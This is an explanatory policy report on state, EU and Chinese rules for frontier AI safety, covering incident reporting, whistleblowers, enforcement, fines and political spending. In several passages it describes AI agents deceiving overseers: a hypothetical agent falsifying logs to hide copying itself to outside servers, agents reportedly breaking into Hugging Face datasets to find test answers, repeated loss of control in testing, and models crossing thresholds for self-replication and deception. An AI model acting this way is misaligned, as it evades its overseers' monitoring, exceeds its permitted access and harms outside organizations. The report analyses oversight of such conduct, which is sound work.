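Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

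The laws also apply to models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets a company choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the company needs the regulator's agreement. These summaries could be a state's first warning of a dangerous model, but the company does the assessment and the state has no right to test the model.

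| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | The same |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
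| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for these fines | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents | No provision |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement at least every two years and pay for the office |
| Further rules | Office may accept equivalent federal reporting rules | Office may write new rules and consider more reporting duties |

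Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties as large ones, but both laws' main fines apply only to large developers. Under SB 53, a smaller developer that ignored its duties could not be fined.

New York's office will probably be a more active regulator than California's. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates responses to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

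New York's registration rule resembles a licensing requirement, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement. But the office has no stated power to reject a complete filing on the grounds that the model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees the company owes.

### A serious incident, step by step

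Both laws require reports of four kinds of "critical safety incidents". The first occurs when someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) and a person dies or is injured as a result. The second is a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and the third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is deception by a model that undermines the developer's controls or monitoring and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

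Suppose that staff at a large developer discover at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that an AI agent has falsified its activity logs for a week to hide that it was copying itself to outside servers. Nobody has been harmed, but the staff conclude that morning that the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the model is also available in New York, the company must tell that state's new office by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. It has until 16 March to tell California's Office of Emergency Services.

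Each report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and say whether it involved internal use. If the agent had also disabled hospital equipment and put patients in immediate danger, the company would have had until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to alert the police or another suitable authority.

If the company told neither state and had already violated New York's law once, the maximum fines for the missing reports would be

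$1 million + $3 million = $4 million.

For a developer that only just counts as large, with revenue of $500 million, that is 0.8% of a year's revenue. For one with revenue of $50 billion, it is

$4 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.008%,

or what the company takes in every 42 minutes. The states could seek more if the company had also broken its framework or lied about the incident. Even so, a large developer has more to fear from bad publicity or a customer's lawsuit than from the fine for a missing report.

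The company is also the first to judge whether it has to report at all. Managers could decide that the agent's deception was a curious bug and did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. Both states let members of the public report incidents, but usually only employees would know about one like this.

### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk.

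The company may not punish employees for making these reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and normally share the reports with directors each quarter. Executives at OpenAI reportedly dismissed safety warnings, and such a channel might at least have made it harder for the board to say it did not know about them.

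Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may not qualify, because assessing risks is not part of the job. "Illusion" is too strong, since California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. The remaining gap is for an engineer who sees a grave danger that breaks no law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

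### Compliance and enforcement so far

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not cover the attack. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Because no injuries were reported and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, only the law's deception rule could have applied. Wiener calls narrowing the law a mistake. Incidents like this one, in which people lose control of a system but nobody gets hurt, are likely to be the most useful warnings of a catastrophe, and the law mostly leaves them out.

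A better definition would not have been enough, because California's deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, and only because Hugging Face told it. A company that monitors its models badly can therefore report later.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 in another way. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said the company had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 was meant to make breaking such commitments punishable. California appears not to have fined anyone under the law so far.

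On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its pilots with outside assessors, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation over the hacking. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its cover the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

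OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has tested these allegations yet. OpenAI said in August that it was isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

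Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each as a violation, the penalty at the same rate would be $2.5 billion per defendant. Penalties under the older law are therefore much less predictable than those under SB 53, and possibly much larger.

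Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. Such an order could restrict how OpenAI tests its models, which no official can do under SB 53. But it would come only after a long lawsuit and after the harm that prompted it.

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual, anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed. By the same date, another department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that choices about these definitions will affect how other governments regulate AI. A higher computing threshold would exempt more companies, while a test based on what models can do might cover dangerous models that needed less training.

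### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court that a law was invalid, or Congress would have to override ("preempt") it. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

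The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

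In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft. It would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and let the federal government block unsafe models. It too would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January. A voter worried about extreme risk could reasonably give up the two states' disclosure rules for the Senate draft's power to block a model, which is worth more. The House draft offers much less in exchange. Any bill that suspended the state laws before the federal rules were ready would leave a period with neither in force.

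### The money on each side

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wants one federal law to replace the states' rules. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the industry's committees are trying to block state rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

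Leading the Future's clearest target was Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in New York. It spent $8.2 million opposing him, nearly three times the largest fine his law allows for a single violation. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The spending also prompted other donors to give. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Axios that he began giving because he feared a rich and ruthless political group would scare politicians into silence. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates of both parties by mid-October. One of the groups, Guardrails Alliance, had raised $11.7 million with support from technology workers.

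Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI employees had revolted. The committee raised nothing in the third quarter, and a spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted donating to it. Although the committee aims to discourage regulation, it spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

The largest network on the other side is Public First, which received Anthropic's $40 million. Amodei and some of Anthropic's researchers also gave to the network's committees. These donors may sincerely want stricter rules, but they also work for a company that would have to follow those rules and could benefit from how they are written.

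### What the money bought in November

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of 6 November. Groups favouring lighter regulation had spent $27.9 million, while those favouring safety rules or curbs on the industry had spent $44.4 million, about 61% of the total. The figures come from reports to the Federal Election Commission and may still change, because committees had until 3 December to file their post-election reports. Some earlier totals also measured different things. Hashim and Irwin had already attributed $28.4 million to Leading the Future and its affiliates in mid-October, and the $48 million that Axios reported included individual donors.

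A strict count of election spending on existential risk would be lower than the $44.4 million, because Guardrails Alliance and another group, Tomorrow Together, mainly object to the industry's power. Gage classes them as populists rather than part of the AI safety movement. Even Public First's candidates campaigned on many other issues.

Leading the Future supported candidates in three competitive general-election races, for a Senate seat in South Carolina and House seats in Montana and North Carolina, and all three lost. Most of its winning candidates ran in safe seats. But it also supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won Florida's 25th district against a Republican supported by Public First.

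The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and will sit in the Congress that may decide whether to override it. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Those losses weaken the network's plan to make AI safety a cause for both parties. Support from both matters because a bill usually needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to pass.

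Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates in the general election and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, and all of them lost. Gage counts this as 11 out of 11, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were ten candidates. Nearly all were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and many would probably have lost anyway. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, is harder to attribute to the national swing, but a single race is weak evidence that the groups' opposition made a difference.

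In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. But votes against data centres may reflect worries about electricity prices or noise, so these results are not a mandate for rules on catastrophic risk. They mainly suggest that candidates can support regulation without angering voters. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

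### Whether states should make these rules

The most common objection to state regulation is that companies must follow a different law in each state. This objection is weak for now because New York copied most of SB 53. A developer that reports every serious incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's, and it can use the same framework in both states. The objection may become stronger, since New York's new office can write its own rules and more states may follow Illinois. Congress could solve the problem by setting a national standard, but banning state rules without replacing them would solve it by removing protections for the public.

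The claim that SB 53 and the RAISE Act burden small firms is even less convincing. A start-up that trains its models with fewer than 10^26 operations has no duties as a developer under either law. A company above that threshold with less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic information and report serious incidents, but nearly all the costly duties fall on larger companies. The laws may instead require too little of small firms, because a model could help a criminal make a biological weapon whatever its developer's revenue. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future.

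Others fear regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules for their own benefit. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI can afford more lawyers and auditors than smaller rivals can, so stricter rules could protect its position. It may also have learned from the attack, or may prefer helping to write the law over leaving it to an angry legislature.

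So far, industry influence has mostly weakened these laws. SB 53 lost its liability provisions after lobbying, and New York cut its fines by 90%. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes New York's changes to a clash between the technology industry and sponsors who wanted stronger rules. Legislators can guard against regulatory capture by exempting small firms from costly duties while keeping large fines for the biggest developers. Rejecting every proposal that a large company supports would block some good ones.

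The best argument for the state laws is that they already exist and let prosecutors punish a company for breaking its own safety framework, which nobody can do under the White House accord. California can also regulate developers that Britain cannot, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in the state. States can correct mistakes in their laws fairly quickly. California, for example, could require reports of any loss of control that affects outside systems, whether or not anyone gets hurt, and set fines as a percentage of revenue. A 1% fine on a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $500 million, which its board would be unlikely to ignore.

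## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

The European Union can fine an AI developer a percentage of its revenue and order a dangerous model off the European market. Both powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that mostly deals with particular uses of AI, such as hiring. One chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. By early December, the Commission had only asked companies for information, but it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

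### Which models pose a systemic risk

Systemic risk is a broader idea than existential risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples easier development of chemical or biological weapons, unintended problems in controlling autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation.

Under Article 51, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to one that does. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can decide that a model is equivalent on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts.

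The model in the earlier example, with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so the AI Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk. It crosses the EU threshold after

10^25 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^11) = 8.3 trillion tokens,

a little over halfway through its training.

The developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or becoming aware of meeting it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Developers have to reserve computing power well in advance, so they should know before training ends that they will meet the threshold. The AI Office could therefore learn of a model months before customers do.

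A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the argument must be based on what the model can do. A company might succeed if its large training run produced a mediocre model, but probably not by pointing to its safety filters, since filters don't change the model's underlying capabilities.

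The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, for instance because it has many users or becomes much more capable when combined with other software. This power matters more now that developers get large gains from computing power used after training. But the Commission would first have to notice the model, and its developer would have no duty to announce it.

### From identifying a risk to reporting an incident

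Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for developers of systemic-risk models. They must also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

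The law states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the detail. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, and the EU published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models and sets out a procedure for them to follow.

Suppose a developer plans to release a new coding agent. Its staff first identify the risks, and must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks that this model might pose.

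Next, they analyse each risk. For loss of control, they might test whether the agent can hide its actions from a monitor, whether it ever tries to, and which outside systems it could reach. They combine the results with other evidence and a description of how harm could happen, then estimate how likely and severe it would be. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too. The chapter makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe enough, and for developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator.

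The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must have defined levels of risk in advance in its safety framework, and must leave a margin for error. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), this decision determines whether the developer can go ahead with developing and using a model, as well as releasing it. If the risk from the coding agent is unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards and assess it again, or hold it back.

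Some safeguards change what the model does or who can use it. The company might filter dangerous material out of the training data, monitor customers' requests, or give access to a small group first. Other safeguards protect the model's weights from theft by criminals, employees or the model itself.

By the time the agent reaches the market, the AI Office should normally have a report explaining why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company does not have to wait for approval. If a serious incident happens later, the company must send a first report. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

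| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights elsewhere | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The five-day rule would cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, because a serious breach counts even if no one is injured. SB 53 mostly leaves out such incidents. As in California, the deadline is counted only from when the company learns of the breach.

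The procedure closely resembles the companies' own frameworks and shares their main weakness, which is that the developer decides how much risk is too much. But under the EU rules, an official can read the developer's reasoning, ask for the evidence and order changes if the reasoning is poor. The usefulness of these powers depends on whether the AI Office has staff who can recognise poor reasoning.

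### Who signed the Code, and what signing changes

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the law. Meta has the same duties as signatories for any systemic-risk model it offers in Europe, but it gives up what Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) calls "legal certainty". Signatories that follow the Code have an officially accepted way to comply, while Meta has to design its own, which the AI Office may not accept.

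Signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). This makes some sense, because a company that has described its methods in a standard form is easier to supervise. But OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and their agents still broke into other organizations' systems, so signing is poor evidence that a company needs less scrutiny.

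### The AI Office's staff and powers

Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff. The Commission does not appear to publish a separate budget for the safety work.

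The AI Office gets outside help from a Scientific Panel of 60 members and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who advises on testing models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). People who work with AI developers can also report violations confidentially through a whistleblower tool. But besides policing frontier models, the office's staff enforce the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices for some AI systems, such as those whose developer also made the underlying model.

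WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out the new powers. The AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of

€15 million ÷ 3% = €500 million.

The maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion. A company of roughly that size would face fines of a few million dollars for failing to report an incident to California and New York.

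The Commission can go further. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Neither the British institute nor CAISI, its American counterpart, has this power.

A case normally starts with a request for information. If a company ignores it, the Commission can send a further request and then fine the company for not replying, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains. Before the Commission fines a company for breaking the safety rules, the company can see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings. A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out this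 procedure. These steps protect companies from careless accusations but take time.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers would stop "humans or AI" from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored a model after release. Separately, the AI Office questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

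In October, the inquiry turned to the summer's hacking incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Scientific Panel also held a special meeting on models that had escaped control.

In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question goes beyond the summer's hacks, because how well models can be monitored affects the evidence in every safety report.

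On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether the law reaches a model under test

A case against OpenAI or Anthropic might fail because the incidents happened during testing. The law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Lawyers who spoke about the cases in October said this put testing outside the AI Office's authority.

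People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument would be strongest for a model that a company already sold in Europe or was about to sell there, because the duty to assess its risks would plainly apply. It would be weaker for a prototype that the company never deliberately released.

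The exemption is meant to let researchers experiment without filing paperwork. An agent that breaks into someone else's servers is no longer just an experiment, and it would be odd if the victim's protection depended on whether the agent was for sale. But judges have to apply the law as written, and its wording seems to favour the companies. The Commission has asked whether the breaches affected organizations based in the EU, which suggests it wants a connection to Europe that does not depend on a model being sold.

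The question matters beyond these two cases because companies may use their strongest models internally for months before release. If the exemption covers all such use, the AI Office could order a model off the market but could do little about one that became dangerous before release. California's law, though much weaker, requires reports on internal use.

### What the simplification package changed

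The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, after complaints that the AI Act was too burdensome. The final version postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

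In the law, "high-risk" refers to uses such as screening job applicants, not to the models most likely to cause a catastrophe. The package did not delay the duties for systemic-risk models, which the AI Office began enforcing on the date set in the original law. The package therefore did little to weaken protections against extreme risk, although it gave some relief to companies that both train models and sell high-risk systems.

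### Whether the rules slow European AI

Google signed the Code but warned that it and the AI Act "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI", as The Decoder reported in 2025. The company objected to approval delays, requirements that go beyond EU copyright law, and demands that could reveal trade secrets. The Trump administration has also criticized the Code.

These complaints are mostly about other parts of the law. The copyright rules apply to every general-purpose model, however safe, and the systemic-risk duties do not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Trade secrets are a fairer concern, since a useful safety report may have to describe how a company trained its model. But the AI Office can keep the report confidential, so the company need not reveal those details to its rivals.

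The threshold also exempts most European companies from the systemic-risk duties. A start-up that trains models with fewer than 10^25 operations has to document them but normally has none of these duties, which apply mainly to a few very large developers, most of them American. That could change as European companies train bigger models, and the Commission would then have good reason to use its power to raise the threshold.

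Google's argument about deployment may be stronger. A developer could launch a new model later in Europe to give its lawyers more time, or leave out a feature, and either would hurt European businesses. Nobody can yet measure how much the systemic-risk rules contribute to such decisions, because the AI Office has had its powers for only four months. Virkkunen argues that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, which is plausible but equally hard to test.

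### Whether the AI Office is too small and too late

There is better evidence for the opposite criticism. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. If the Commission opens a formal case in January, it will have taken about six months to get to the point where it can start building one. OpenAI has released newer models in the meantime, so any correction it had to make might come too late for the models involved in the attack.

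Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office had no enforcement powers until August, which explains part of the delay, but the two months it then took to send formal requests about the attack are harder to excuse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism in Europe over the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

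Three European nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example about computing power and test results. They also want the AI Office to use all its powers, from evaluating models to issuing fines and removing models from the market.

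A small regulator can be useful without repeating every test if it concentrates on a few models, hires independent experts and uses the threat of a large fine to get honest answers. The AI Office has studied how to judge the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). It has also sought expert advice on embedded evaluations (European Commission, *Call for participants*). If it turned the results into firm requirements, it could define who counts as an independent evaluator, which the White House accord leaves open.

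Even so, 36 people cannot closely follow several companies whose models change every few months. Hiring more staff would do more for safety than writing further rules, because the AI Office already has most of the legal powers it needs over models on the market. The main exception is internal use of models, where the law may need to change if the companies win the argument over testing.

Even with more staff, the AI Office could not use its strongest power to stop a developer from training and using a model in California. A British ban would have the same limit. But a company that expects large European sales might fix the problem to avoid losing that market.

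## China's safety measures and its talks with the United States

The Chinese government could stop a Chinese company from training a dangerous model in China and using it there, whereas a European recall order or a Californian lawsuit would do little. It has more power over its technology companies than Western governments have over theirs, but so far it has used that power mainly to control chatbots' output. Its measures against extreme risk are newer and mostly voluntary. It has agreed on paper with the United States to a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

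### Content rules and extreme risk

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to assess the chatbot's safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, explained how to do the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

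The 31 risks include inciting subversion, ethnic discrimination, false information and breaches of privacy, but not helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. A model that could break into a hospital's network could therefore still pass by avoiding forbidden political subjects. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

These rules still matter for extreme risk, because they give a regulator a say before release. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have no such power. If China added tests for weapons and loss of control to the assessment, it would have a working system for keeping dangerous chatbots from its public. But the rules exempt models that a company only researches or uses internally, so they have much the same gap as the EU's rules.

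### What China says about loss of control

The main Chinese document on extreme risk is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, from September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The second, from September 2025, makes preventing loss of control a guiding principle. It also covers the danger that AI will spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the risks of open models that anyone can modify.

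The framework is guidance for companies and the people who write technical standards. The government cannot fine a company for ignoring it. But Chinese standards often start as guidance and later become requirements, so the framework is a reasonable sign of what regulators may ask for.

Binding law covers much less. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI that commits the state to improving ethical rules, monitoring and assessing risks, and strengthening supervision. The article gives developers no specific duties on loss of control. Since November 2025, a separate regulation has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour. The government could learn of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face through these reports if the victim were in China, but it would be unlikely to learn of a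 model that deceived its developer without damaging a network.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, signed safety commitments organized by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about how their models work. They face no legal penalty for breaking these commitments. DeepSeek and Zhipu received Fs in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 grades, which suggests the promises had not yet produced much that outsiders could see.

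### The Chinese counterpart to an AI safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes, which gives foreign officials an obvious group to invite to meetings. It launched in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. The association is a network of existing organizations, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whereas Britain's institute is a single government body with its own testers. The association does not appear to publish a staff count or a budget.

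In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. For each area, the researchers set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception.

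Those results are too old to be reassuring now, because the best open Chinese models are only months behind closed ones in cyber ability. But the laboratory's work shows that researchers in China are testing for the same dangers as researchers in the West.

Developers themselves have published less. DeepSeek's September 2025 paper in *Nature* on its R1 model included safety results, but these mostly concerned harmful answers and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, found that the number of Chinese papers on the safety of frontier models more than doubled in the year to mid-2025. That count doesn't measure the papers' quality or show whether companies use the methods. The Chinese government does not appear to publish a figure for its spending on extreme AI risk, so nobody can fairly compare it with Britain's £66 million a year.

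### The September summit

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met that November, they agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this agreement in their written accounts of the meeting.

The 2026 talks began as an addition to trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also discussed AI when they met in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

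Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit three days later. At the White House he said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep its development under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House* (2026).

Each government then published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI, which are almost identical. In both, the governments announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the White House version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses the term AI throughout.

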